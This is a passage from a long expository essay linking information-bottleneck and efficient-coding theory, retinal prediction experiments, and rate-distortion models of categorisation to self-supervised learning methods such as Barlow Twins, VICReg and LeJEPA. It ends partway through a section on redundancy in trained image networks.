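Predictive information is an amount, and an animal also needs to know which features of its past carry it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give a general way to find them. They take a signal X, which a summary M has to compress, and a second variable Y, which determines what is relevant. The best summary minimises

L = I(X;M) − β I(M;Y).

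The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the signal, and the second rewards the bits it carries about Y. The constant β sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. When β is zero, the best summary treats all signals the same, and as β grows it becomes more detailed. In the solution, two signals tend to share a summary if they imply similar probabilities for Y, however different they are otherwise.

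In the wall example, let X be the first patch and Y the other three. A summary that contains only the state of the sun scores 1 − β, an empty summary scores 0, and the whole patch scores 4 − β. If β is above 1, the sun has the lowest score. Adding the crack would raise the score by one bit and give no information about the other patches, so the bottleneck always leaves it out. CorEx, by contrast, scored the sun and the sun-plus-crack equally. By the same reasoning, whenever two parts have an exact natural latent and β is above 1, the bottleneck summary of one part must contain the natural latent and nothing else about that part.

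But the result depends on Y. For a recording of speech, Y could be a transcript of the words or the identity of the speaker, and a summary made to predict one could drop information needed only for the other. Tishby and colleagues also mention faces and names. A photograph of a face and a written name have almost nothing physical in common, but both indicate who somebody is. A summary of the photograph made to predict the name would keep the person's identity and drop the expression and the lighting. If Y were the person's mood, the summary would keep the expression.

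Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known, and they say that no single balance between compression and relevance is right. The method therefore can't establish by itself which details a mind ought to drop. But once an experimenter has chosen Y, the method gives a limit on how much information about Y any summary of a given size can carry, and the experimenter can measure how close a real nervous system comes to that limit.

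### How close the retina comes to the limit

Palmer, Marre and colleagues did this for the salamander retina in *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013; journal version 2015). They showed the retina a dark bar that moved as if a spring pulled it towards the centre of the screen while random forces pushed it around. The bar had some inertia, so its path was partly predictable. They divided the recording into windows of a sixtieth of a second, in which nearly every ganglion cell fired once or not at all, and treated the activity of up to seven cells in each window as a string of ones and zeros.

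All that can be known about the bar's future depends on its present position and velocity. Knowing both exactly would take an infinite amount of information, so a code with a limited number of bits has to divide them between the two. A code that uses 0.42 bits mostly on position can capture 0.40 bits about where the bar goes next, while one that uses them mostly on velocity captures only 0.18 bits. The information bottleneck gives the most information about the bar's future that a code can capture with a given number of bits.

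To measure how much the cells reveal about the bar's future path, Palmer and colleagues had to show the same future path many times. They made thirty continuations of the bar's path and gave each one a hundred different pasts that converged on it. The cells' activity couldn't depend on which continuation was coming long before the paths converged, but it did just before, because the bar's position and motion already fitted one continuation better than the others.

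Palmer and colleagues found that one group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. A code carrying that much about the past can carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the group achieved 0.98 ± 0.39 of that limit. For times further in the future, the group's predictive information declined along with the limit. Each of the 53 recorded cells belonged to at least one group that came close to the limit.

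This is suggestive, but the error is large enough that a group at 60 per cent of the limit would also be consistent with the measurement. The groups near the limit were also not a random sample. Each of the 53 cells belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, so with errors this large some groups would probably look nearly optimal by luck. Palmer and colleagues say that many groups weren't near the limit and shouldn't be expected to be, since later neurons determine which cells' signals the brain combines. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether the brain combines the signals from the groups near the limit.

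The bar also had very little private detail for the retina to discard, since it had no texture and nothing else was moving. The experiment can therefore show that groups of cells divide their few bits sensibly between position and velocity, but not that the retina discards unpredictable detail from a natural scene. *Discovering flexible codes for prediction across timescales in the retina* addresses a different limitation. Instead of testing for optimality at one chosen interval, it estimates how far ahead a code would have to predict to match the cells best, and finds that this interval shifts when the statistics of the moving bar change.

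Palmer and colleagues also found that redundancy between cells depended on which moment of the bar's path they examined. The cells carried the most information about the bar's position 80 milliseconds earlier, and that information was redundant between cells, as in earlier recordings. The redundancy shrank for later positions, and there were hints of synergy for positions far in the future.

### Prediction without seeing the world

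A brain has no independent access to the stimulus, so it can't learn to predict the bar by comparing the retina's signals with the bar. But it could learn to predict the retina's next signals from its present ones. Palmer and colleagues tested how well this might work with a film of fish swimming in a tank. They took four cells, which have sixteen possible patterns of activity, and imagined another neuron that fires only for some of those patterns. There are 65,536 possible rules for when that neuron fires, few enough to try them all.

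On average, the best rule kept 82 per cent of the information the four cells carried about their own next pattern. A simple neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold did nearly as well. The rules that kept more predictive information also tended to carry more information about the film, although nobody had used the film to choose them. In the experiment with the bar, some of the best rules made the imaginary neuron respond to motion at a steady speed.

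This may be more interesting for natural abstraction than the comparison with the theoretical limit, because a search for what one set of signals shares with a later set found a feature of the outside world. The predictor neurons exist only in the calculation, so the result shows that a brain could extract features like motion this way, but not that any brain does.

### Surprises and predictions

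Palmer and colleagues present their principle as very different from redundancy reduction. Simple versions of predictive coding transmit only the surprises, but Palmer and colleagues argue that the brain needs to do the opposite and encode the features of the past that good predictions depend on, so that predictive information is immediately available. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, start from the more traditional idea that removing predictable information makes a code efficient. They also complain that cortex researchers use the same terms for different things.

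A signal can still be used for prediction after its predictable part is removed, but the reader has to combine it with earlier signals to predict as well as before. Suppose a quantity has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and each new value is 0.9 times the last plus an independent random change. The present value carries 1.20 bits about the next one. The latest surprise, which is the part of the present value that earlier values don't predict, carries only 0.12 bits about the next value. If a neuron transmits only surprises, another neuron that reads them one at a time can therefore predict little. But the whole sequence of surprises is enough to reconstruct the present value, so a reader with a memory gets the full 1.20 bits.

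The two objectives lead to different codes when a code can't keep everything. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, put several versions of efficient coding into one mathematical framework and compared codes that best recover past input with codes that best predict future input. When noise is low, neurons that encode the past always decorrelate their inputs, as Barlow's theory suggests, but neurons that encode the future may either decorrelate or correlate them, depending on the statistics of the stimulus.

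Two examples show, without the full theory, how prediction can make a cell's output either more or less correlated over time than its input. Suppose a cell receives light from a lamp that slowly brightens and dims behind flickering leaves. If the flicker is different at every moment, the best way to predict the light is to average over the recent past. The average changes more slowly than the light itself, so the cell's output is more correlated from moment to moment than its input. A cell that only had to encode past input would gain nothing by averaging away the flicker, as long as there was little noise. Now suppose the cell tracks a heavy object moving at a nearly constant speed. A good prediction requires the object's velocity, which is the difference between its successive positions, and taking differences removes much of the correlation.

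Whether an efficient code keeps a detail depends on what the code is for. The flicker of the leaves is worth encoding if the aim is to reconstruct the scene, but not if the aim is to predict it. For films of natural scenes, Chalk and colleagues found that the two aims lead to qualitatively different sensitivity to motion and different degrees of sparseness. They suggest that different types of sensory cell may serve different aims, which would explain why real cells respond in such varied ways.

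That is plausible, and it fits the differences that Karamanlis and colleagues observed between types of retinal cell. But it makes the general theory harder to test, because a cell that looks inefficient for one purpose may be efficient for another. A good match between a neuron and a code is strong evidence only if the experimenter specified the purpose before looking at the neuron.

### Two principles of categorisation

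Both ideas appear in the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's 1978 account of why people have the categories they do. She proposed that two principles govern categorisation. The first, *cognitive economy*, is that categories should provide a great deal of information about the environment while using as few resources as possible. The second is that the world people perceive has structure, with some combinations of attributes occurring more often than others. For instance, something with feathers is much more likely to have wings than something with fur is.

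The first principle resembles efficient coding and the second resembles natural abstraction. Rosch thought the two worked together, and Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, explains how they could. He uses *rate-distortion theory*, Shannon's account of codes that allow errors. The *rate* is the number of bits a signal carries about the thing it describes, and the *distortion* is the average penalty for errors when a receiver reconstructs that thing from the signal. For a fair coin toss, a receiver makes no errors with one bit, is wrong half the time with no bits, and can be wrong only 11 per cent of the time with half a bit per toss.

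Martínez imagines a world of objects with two measurable features, such as length and weight. The objects fall into four round clusters of equal size. Someone who receives no signal about an object does best by guessing the centre of the whole collection, which gives an average squared error of about 30.6. Two bits are enough to identify the object's cluster, and they reduce the error to about 1.93. Reducing the error to zero for his 4,000 sample objects would take about 12 bits per object.

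At two bits, the best code has four signals, and the receiver decodes each as the centre of a cluster. Martínez uses this to soften an old dispute over whether concepts are simple symbols or bodies of information about a class. The four signals are simple symbols, but encoding and decoding rely on *prototypes*, summaries of what a typical member of each class is like. Psychologists introduced prototypes partly to explain why people recognise some members of a category faster than others. In this code, the members recognised faster would be those nearest the centre of their cluster.

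### Nine features and one bit

A second example from Martínez is close enough to natural latents for a direct comparison. Nine yes-or-no features, such as whether an animal has wings or lays eggs, depend on a hidden variable that is on half the time. Each feature independently matches the hidden variable 95 per cent of the time. Nine bits would describe any object completely, but because the features are correlated, about 3.6 bits are enough on average. In the best one-bit code, the bit indicates whether most of the features are present. The receiver then guesses that all nine are present or that none are, and gets only 5 per cent of the features wrong.

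The hidden variable satisfies the mediation condition exactly, but it is only a rough natural latent over the nine features, because a single feature leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about it. If we treat the features as three groups of three, any one group leaves only about 0.04 bits, and the approximation becomes quite good. Martínez points out that the encoder's signal corresponds most closely to the hidden variable, even though the encoder sees only the nine features. In this case, limited capacity makes an efficient code drop the detail specific to each feature and keep what the features share.

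But this happens partly because the example counts every error equally. Suppose one of the nine features is whether the animal is dangerous. The majority signal gets this wrong 5 per cent of the time. A signal that reports only whether the animal is dangerous never gets it wrong, but guesses based on it are wrong 9.5 per cent of the time for each of the other eight features. If a mistake about danger is more than about seven times as bad as any other mistake, the second signal is better, even though the majority signal is the best summary of all nine features.

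Martínez gives an example in which the penalty changes the shape of the categories. Under the usual measures of distance, the regions that share a signal have no holes or dents. But if all that matters is how far something is from one fixed point, as with a golf ball and the hole, the best categories are rings around that point. Two balls equally far from the hole on opposite sides then share a category, while a ball between them and nearer the hole falls outside it.

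Efficient coding can produce categories even when features share no information. If two features are independent and every combination is equally likely, they have no natural latent beyond a constant. But an efficient code that minimizes squared error still divides the range into regions and gives each region its own prototype. Experimenters could compare the theories by testing whether people shown evenly spread objects still form stable categories. If they did, correlated attributes couldn't be the whole explanation.

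### The odd ones out

Both of these worlds are calculations that involved no human participants. Martínez compared the approach with human behaviour using an experiment that J. D. Smith and Minda published in 1998. People learned to sort fourteen items, each with six yes-or-no features, into two classes of seven. Most items in the first class had few or none of the features, and most in the second had nearly all of them. Each class also had one item that looked as though it belonged in the other. The one in the first class had five of the six features, and the one in the second had only one.

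At first, people put the two odd items in the wrong classes, and with practice they began to get them right. A model that compares each item with a prototype never learns the odd items. A model that compares it with *exemplars*, individual members of the class that a person remembers, doesn't reproduce the early mistakes. Some psychologists concluded that people begin with prototypes and later switch to exemplars. (For a large category with one tight cluster it would be hard to tell, because the average distance to many exemplars is a good guide to the distance from the prototype.)

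Martínez explains this without a switch. He treats the class as a seventh feature and calculates the best code for all seven at each rate. At around one bit, the code can convey little more than whether most features are present, so it misplaces both odd items. As the rate rises, the code has room for exceptions and places them correctly more often. If practice increases how much information people use about each item, they should make the same mistakes as the code, in the same order.

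This experiment is the closest thing here to direct evidence about what people discard, and it doesn't favour a fixed rule. The early answers look as if people kept the shared pattern and ignored the rest. But the later answers require details specific to individual items, because the general pattern isn't enough to classify the odd items correctly. People evidently retain such details when they have had enough practice and the task requires it. The experimenters also made the classes cut across the natural clusters, so the results are a poor guide to the categories people form when nobody corrects them.

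Critics of the supposed switch pointed out that learners might give the early answers because they begin by attending to only one or a few features. Martínez replies that when features are highly correlated, this amounts to using a low-rate code. That is a fair description of group averages, but the two accounts predict different mistakes for individuals. Someone who went by the majority of features would misplace exactly the two odd items. Someone who looked only at the fourth feature would also misplace two items, but one would be an ordinary member of the second class, and they would place that class's odd member correctly. If different people attended to different features, the odd items would still have the worst average scores, so the group's learning curve can't show which strategy people used, though each person's mistakes might.

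Martínez doesn't claim to match the detailed scores. His calculation has no adjustable settings, which makes its success with the general pattern more impressive, but it doesn't show how people learn the code or how much computation they need. Another model, described by T. L. Griffiths and colleagues in 2011, produces the same crossing pattern by gradually estimating how many clusters the items form. That model describes the structure of the items rather than reducing the number of bits needed to encode them, so Smith and Minda's results fit a theory based on Rosch's second principle about as well as one based on her first.

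## What do networks learn when trained to keep shared information and remove redundancy between units?

Some artificial networks have a training objective that combines the aims of both theories. The network receives two views of the same thing. Training rewards outputs that agree across the views and penalises units that duplicate one another. This is a form of *self-supervised learning*, which doesn't require people to label the data.

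The two theories suggest that such a network should keep what the views share and lose the private detail of each. Like a natural latent, the shared content should be unique only up to a recoding, so no single unit need represent the sun or anything else a person would name.

### Neighbouring patches

Learning from agreement goes back to the early 1990s. Becker and Hinton (1992), in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, assumed that different parts of the sensory input have common causes in the world. They gave small network modules separate but related parts of the input and trained them to produce outputs that agreed, without providing the correct answers.

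A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images, one for each eye. Each image alone looks like random dots, but together they show a surface in depth, because the sideways shift between matching dots depends on how far away the surface is. On a smooth surface, neighbouring patches have unrelated dots but nearly the same depth. The dot pattern is therefore private to each patch, and the depth is roughly a natural latent over the patches. Becker and Hinton's modules learned to signal depth, although no knowledge of a third dimension was built into the network.

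The modules could also agree by producing the same constant output, so the objective has to rule that out. Becker and Hinton (1991), in *Learning spatially coherent properties of the visual world in connectionist networks*, used an objective called IMAX. For two modules with one output each, a and b, it minimises

log Var(a − b) − log Var(a + b).

Halving both outputs doesn't change the ratio of the variance of their sum to the variance of their difference, so the modules can't raise it by shrinking their outputs towards a constant. The ratio rises only when the outputs become more alike relative to how much they vary. If the outputs have equal variances, the ratio is 1 when their correlation is zero, 19 when it is 0.9, and 199 when it is 0.99.

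Neighbouring depths on a curved surface aren't quite equal, so Becker and Hinton trained further layers to predict the depth of one region from the depths around it.

### Two views and one matrix

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, applied a similar idea to ordinary photographs. They named the method after Horace Barlow and took its second aim from his 1961 paper. (They also tried IMAX on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but couldn't get it to work.)

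The network trains on two views of each photograph, made by cropping and resizing it at random. The views may also be mirrored, recoloured, turned grey or blurred, or have their bright tones inverted. Both views go through the same *encoder*, which produces 2,048 numbers for each, and the same *projector*, which turns these into 8,192 numbers called the *embedding*. The training objective applies to the embedding, but other tasks later use the encoder's output.

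For a batch of photographs, let C_ij be the correlation between unit i's output for the first view and unit j's output for the second. These correlations form a square matrix, and the network minimises

L = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij².

The first term applies the redundancy condition across views. It is zero when each unit gives matching outputs for the two views, which a unit can do only by encoding something that either view reveals. The second term applies redundancy reduction across units. It is zero when no unit's output for one view is correlated with a different unit's output for the other.

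The damp wall shows how the terms work together. Let the two views be its first two patches, which share two facts, whether the sun is out and whether the wall is damp. Suppose that the network has only two units. Zbontar and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.005, which gives these losses:

| First unit | Second unit | First term | Second term, before multiplying by λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
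| Sun | Damp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one of sun and damp | Damp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sun | Sun | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Sun | Crack in the patch | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network should therefore keep both shared facts and drop the crack. The penalty for duplicating the sun is a hundredth of the penalty for signalling a private mark, so if the sun were the only shared fact, encoding it twice would be better than encoding the sun and the crack.

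The second row has the same loss as the first, so the objective doesn't favour a separate unit for the sun. Mixing features can even lower the loss. Suppose two uncorrelated features have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 across distorted views. If each has its own unit, the first term is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. If the two units instead signal the features' sum and difference, suitably scaled, both correlations are 0.7 and the first term falls to 0.18. The second term, after multiplication by λ, rises by only 0.0004.

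The second term is also weaker than Barlow's ideal of a factorial code, because it penalizes only pairwise correlations. If one unit signalled sun, another signalled damp, and a third signalled whether exactly one of the two was present, the loss would still be zero, although the three units, like the three coins, would have a total correlation of one bit. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024), which builds on Barlow Twins, makes the same distinction between pairwise and higher-order redundancy.

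### What happens when a term is missing

Zbontar and colleagues measured how much a network had learned by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its output, a test known as a *linear probe*. The classifier sorted ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. After full training, it got 73.2 per cent right, compared with 76.5 per cent for a network of the same kind trained on the labels from the start.

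They removed each term in turn, using shorter training runs:

| Objective | Correct on first guess |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 71.4% |
| Agreement across views only | 57.3% |
| Decorrelation across units only | 0.1% |

Random guessing among a thousand categories would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Decorrelation alone teaches the network nothing useful, because units can satisfy it by signalling unrelated details instead of shared information.

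A network trained only for agreement between views can *collapse*. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse, where every input gets nearly the same embedding, from dimensional collapse, where the embeddings vary in only a few directions. If an objective only minimised the distance between the embeddings of two views, a constant output would be a perfect solution. The first term of Barlow Twins already discourages this, because a correlation of 1 requires a unit to vary. But that term still allows all 8,192 units to encode the same shared fact, which the second term is meant to prevent.

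The 57.3 per cent result indicates serious but far from total damage. One plausible reason is that the probe reads the encoder's output, which can stay varied even if the projector's output has collapsed.

Zbontar and colleagues also derive the objective from the information bottleneck. They want a representation M that carries as much information as possible about the original photograph X and as little as possible about how it was distorted. That means making H(M) large and H(M|X) small, because any variation in M that remains once X is fixed comes from the distortion. Entropy is hard to estimate for thousands of units from one batch, so they treat M as Gaussian. If each unit has a fixed variance, a Gaussian has the most entropy when its units are uncorrelated. Two units with a correlation of 0.9 have 1.2 bits less joint entropy than two uncorrelated ones. The loss they use is a simpler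 substitute, which gave better results than the entropy formula.

The number of units is fixed, and decorrelating them lets them carry more of the information that the views share. In Barlow's 1961 paper, the purpose of reducing redundancy was instead to save impulses.

*VICReg* (2021), by Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun, uses a loss with three terms. The first penalises the squared distance between the two views' embeddings. The second penalises any unit whose standard deviation falls below 1, which rules out a constant output. The third penalises covariance between different units. VICReg calculates the variances and covariances within each view separately, whereas Barlow Twins correlates one view's units with the other's.

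### When agreement is enough for a later task

People usually train such a network for use in a later task. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, worked out when this should succeed. Let Y be the quantity to be predicted in that task, and let A and B be the two views. Let ε_A be the average squared difference between the best prediction of Y from A alone and the best prediction from both views, and define ε_B in the same way for B.

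Now suppose that we have only view A. We use it to infer what B is probably like, and then predict Y from that inference alone. Tosh and colleagues prove that, compared with the best prediction from both views, the average squared error is at most

ε_A + 2√(ε_A ε_B) + ε_B.

If Y is whether the sun is out, either patch is enough to predict it, so both terms are zero and the prediction by way of the second patch is perfect. If Y is whether the first patch has a crack, ε_A is still zero, but the second patch gives no information about Y. The best prediction from the second patch is always one half, so ε_B is 0.25. The prediction by way of the second patch is then also one half, and its error equals the bound.

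They apply this to *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to distinguish genuine pairs of views from mismatched ones. The ideal network calculates

log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

the logarithm of how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance. If two patches of the wall share only the sun, the ratio is 2 when they agree about it and 0 when they disagree. The cracks, stains and nails make no difference to it. Tosh and colleagues show that a linear function of a representation built from this quantity can predict Y almost as well as the best method of any kind, provided that ε_A and ε_B are small.

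They also ask how large the representation must be. If a hidden variable with k possible values makes the two views independent, k dimensions are enough. This is the mediation condition again, with the hidden variable as the mediator.

The guarantee concerns a particular Y, however, and says little about whether the representation picks out the right variables in the world.

### Separating content from style

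von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, address that question. They suppose that an image comes from two groups of hidden variables, which they call content and style. Content is identical in both views, while the distortion may change any of the style variables. The image is a smooth function of content and style, and both can be worked out from it.

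Most earlier proofs about recovering hidden variables assumed that the variables were independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow the variables to depend on one another, and allow content to affect style. For example, if polar bears usually appear in bright surroundings, the kind of animal can count as content even though it helps predict the lighting, which is style.

They prove that an encoder recovers the content if it matches the two views' representations while maximizing the representation's entropy. "Recovers" means that the content and the representation determine each other. Matching keeps style out, and maximizing entropy prevents the encoder from leaving out some of the content. This result is closely related to the uniqueness result for natural latents. A constant or any single shared fact meets the redundancy condition, so an objective that rewards only agreement does not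 favor the largest redundant variable.

The theorem relies on differences between views, which a search for independent components in single images can't use. But like the uniqueness result, it identifies the content only as a block, so it doesn't separate an object's shape from its size. The proof also concerns an ideal encoder that maximises entropy. Barlow Twins uses decorrelation as a proxy for maximising entropy, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

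### Who decides what is private?

What counts as content depends on the distortions as well as the photographs. Mirroring, for example, turns a "b" into a "d". If training treats the mirrored version as another view of the same letter, then the direction the letter faces is style, and an ideal network will give both letters the same representation. A reading system built on that network would need another source of information to tell "b" from "d".

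Randomly changing a photograph's colours or converting it to grey also makes its exact colour unreliable across views. This may help a network recognise chairs, but not tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. In Wentworth and Lorell's bicycle example, though, colour is the repeated information. The photograph contains this repetition, but the distortions prevent the objective from measuring it.

Zbontar and colleagues found that removing some of the distortions makes Barlow Twins perform noticeably worse. They accept that this can be seen as a disadvantage, but argue that it gives the experimenter better control over what the network ignores. Both points seem right. The distortions are a kind of indirect supervision, because people choose them knowing what they want the network to recognise. Good performance on object categories is therefore weaker evidence for natural abstraction than it would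 be if the views came from the world without human selection. Becker and Hinton's neighbouring patches come closer to meeting that condition, since the surface determines what they share.

The loss of private detail matters even without any distortion. Suppose a hospital trains a network on pairs of scans and blood tests, and a fracture shows only on the scan. A representation that keeps only what the scans and tests share will be useless for finding fractures, however good it is for diseases that affect both. The terms ε_A and ε_B measure this kind of loss. One remedy is to give each view some extra units for its own detail, much as a condensation keeps private detail in notebooks with a single tag.

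In practice, the encoder may lose less private detail than the theory predicts. The objective acts on the projector's output, so the encoder can keep this detail as long as the projector removes it.

### From uncorrelated to independent

According to Balestriero and LeCun, leading methods in 2025 prevented collapse with a delicate combination of tricks, such as training one network to match a slowly changing copy of itself. LeJEPA replaces these tricks with the single requirement that embeddings follow an *isotropic Gaussian* distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. JEPA stands for *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, a network that predicts the embedding of one view from that of another instead of predicting its pixels.

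The argument for equal variances depends on not knowing what the network will be used for. Suppose that an embedding has variances of 1.9 and 0.1 in two directions, and that somebody fits a linear probe to noisy labels. The uncertainty in each of the probe's weights is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction, so the total is proportional to 1/1.9 + 1/0.1, or about 10.5. If the same total variance is split equally, it is 1/1 + 1/1, or 2. For probes that predict from nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun also show that the Gaussian shape minimises a measure of bias. A different distribution could be better for a task chosen in advance.

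LeJEPA trains embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, which is a factorial code. This is a stricter condition than the uncorrelated units that Barlow Twins and VICReg aim for. Let u be a Gaussian number with variance 1, and let v equal u or −u depending on a coin toss. The two are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so VICReg doesn't penalize them. But u determines v apart from its sign, and a plot of the pairs forms an X. Balestriero and LeCun detect such cases by projecting the embeddings onto many random directions and comparing each projection with a Gaussian. When the X is projected onto one of its diagonals, half of the points land exactly on zero, which would not happen with a Gaussian. If the projections in every direction are Gaussian, the whole distribution must be Gaussian. Training uses a new set of directions at each step, so a few hundred at a time are enough.

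If the test checked only the mean and variance of each projection, LeJEPA would become VICReg. Balestriero and LeCun advise against this because it allows shortcuts like the X.

Full independence could conflict with the aim of keeping only shared information. The two damp patches share only two bits, one for the sun and one for the damp. A third unit that varied independently of both would have to signal private detail, because any function of the shared bits depends on them. Training a network with plenty of spare units therefore requires a compromise between the two aims, and the outcome depends on the weight given to each. LeJEPA has one such weight to set, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend giving the Gaussian requirement 5 per cent of the total.

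LeJEPA works without the earlier tricks. Balestriero and LeCun trained about fifty networks of eight different types on a small set of images in ten categories, and all of them scored between 91.5 and 95 per cent in linear probes. The highest reported score on the full ImageNet is 79 per cent, but that network is much bigger than the one in Barlow Twins, so comparing their scores isn't a fair test of the objectives. The results against I-JEPA, an earlier method of the same family, are mixed. Averaged over eight other image collections, with all the labels available, LeJEPA's best network scored 79.5 per cent, while I-JEPA's networks scored between 78.5 and 80.8 per cent, in some cases with more training data. LeJEPA's improvement is mainly that it is simpler and trains in fewer passes through the data.

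### Recovering a Gaussian world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, narrow down the recoding that remains. In their model, the world has several independent Gaussian latent variables z, and an unknown process turns them into observations. The second view comes from slightly altered latent variables,

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The network has as many outputs as there are latent variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the outputs are exactly Gaussian and agree across views as closely as possible, they must be a rotation of z, possibly with a reflection.

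Agreement between views is highest when the outputs contain no nonlinear part, because nonlinear functions of z are less repeatable than z itself. If z has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 across views, the quadratic function z² − 1, which is uncorrelated with z, has a correlation of only 0.81, and the corresponding cubic function has 0.73. An output with half its variance from z and half from the quadratic function would have a correlation of 0.855.

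The proof depends on agreement between the two views. If we rotate each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the points swirl but their distribution stays exactly the same, so a test for independence can't distinguish the swirled variables from the originals. Comparing the two views does distinguish them, because the swirl makes nearby values of z less alike.

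Surprisingly, the proof needs only uncorrelated outputs with equal variances, not the rest of the Gaussian requirement. In this world, VICReg should therefore do as well as LeJEPA, and in simulations it did. With up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear function of either method's outputs accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the true variables. With 4,096, both methods failed at the usual batch size, though LeJEPA recovered with a larger one. A third, contrastive method fell to about 73 per cent with larger numbers of latent variables, which the researchers attribute to a setting they held fixed.

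Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only a Gaussian one guarantees linear recovery. Linear independent component analysis fails on Gaussian sources only because it can't determine their rotation, which linear recovery in this sense doesn't require.

Klindt and colleagues tested networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the best networks recovered about 95 per cent of the variance in the angles. Recovery was much worse when the images came from an arm carrying out tasks. With views one or two frames apart, a linear probe recovered more than 70 per cent of the variance in one joint's angle and almost none in the other's, although both angles were nearly identical across the views. Plans made with these networks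 also took less direct routes to their goals. The experiment can't show which failed assumption was responsible, because the arm's movements broke several at once. It does show that a network can lose shared information that a later task needs.

A network can also lose shared information because it has too few outputs. With eight latent variables and fewer than eight outputs, the networks kept some of the variables nearly intact and lost most of the others, instead of keeping imprecise versions of all eight. Klindt and colleagues don't yet know what determines which variables a network keeps.

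Every latent variable in this model persists equally well from one view to the next, so the theorem doesn't show whether networks drop detail found in only one view. Klindt and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the real world's latent variables are Gaussian. They suggest that many useful variables are sums of small effects, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. This is reasonable for a variable like temperature, but less so for whether an animal is a dog or a cat.

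They used linear probes to detect nine features that people had annotated in natural photographs from ImageNet. Adjusted for how common each answer was, the average accuracy was 67.7 per cent for LeJEPA, 58.9 per cent for DINO (an older method trained on the same photographs) and 55.5 per cent for raw pixels. LeJEPA's outputs evidently make these features easier to read, but the probe needed people's labels to find the direction for each one. We would expect this if training fixes the shared content but not its axes.

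## How redundant are the representations of networks trained for other goals, and do they agree?

Barlow Twins and its successors have little duplication between units because their training objective penalises it. Most networks learn other tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word, with no explicit reward for agreement or penalty for duplication, so they are a better test of the two theories' predictions.

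Efficient coding predicts that a network short of capacity will have few units that duplicate one another, but it allows duplicates when capacity is ample or signals are unreliable. Duplicates in a large network that already fits its training data perfectly are therefore compatible with the theory. A network whose layers were full of duplicates while it failed at its task for lack of information would count against the theory.

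Natural abstraction predicts that separately trained networks agree most about information that appears in many places in their data. The theory would be seriously weakened if networks agreed just as much about details found in only one place, or if capable networks had learned the same repeated information but nobody could translate one network's version into another's.

### Copies in wide layers

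In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) examined the last layer before the output in image classification networks. They kept a random group of units from a wide layer, silenced the rest and measured how well the network performed without retraining. One network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and two others sorted small photographs, one into 10 categories and the other into 100.

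Very small groups did badly, but a random group of more than about 50 units for the digits, 100 for the ten categories or 200 for the hundred was enough to classify nearly every training image correctly. Such a group also behaved like a copy of the whole layer, in that a linear function of its activity could reconstruct the activity of every unit almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise. The layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 units, enough for about ten, five and five such copies.

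The extra copies still improved accuracy on new images. The error fell towards that of an average over many networks, and the remaining gap halved each time the number of units quadrupled. The error in an average of independent measurements shrinks at the same rate. Copies help noisy neurons in much the same way, but an artificial unit always gives the same output for the same input, so the "noise" here consists of fixed differences between the copies.

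Copies appeared only in networks that fitted their training images perfectly. On ImageNet, the largest network had 8,192 units in its last layer but still got about 8 per cent of the training images wrong, and it contained no copies. Even half of the layer wasn't enough to reconstruct the rest. This is what efficient coding predicts when capacity is scarce. The training errors are evidence of scarcity separate from the absence of copies, so the reasoning isn't circular.

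Spare capacity wasn't enough, however. Doimo and colleagues trained their networks with *weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of the connection strengths. Without the penalty, a ten-category network of the same width didn't form copies. One possible reason is that weight decay penalizes reading from several copies less than reading from one unit. A connection of strength 1 from a single unit adds 1 to the penalty, while connections of strength 1/4 from four copies have the same effect and add 4 × 1/16, or 1/4. (The copies also need incoming connections, which could cancel this advantage.) Efficient coding explains why a network has room for copies, but whether they form also depends on training.

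### What a fifth of the units can do

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) reports a lot of redundancy in the same type of ImageNet network in which Doimo and colleagues found no copies. The network's last layer before the output has 2,048 units. A linear probe trained on a random 20 per cent of them to sort small photographs into ten categories came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer.

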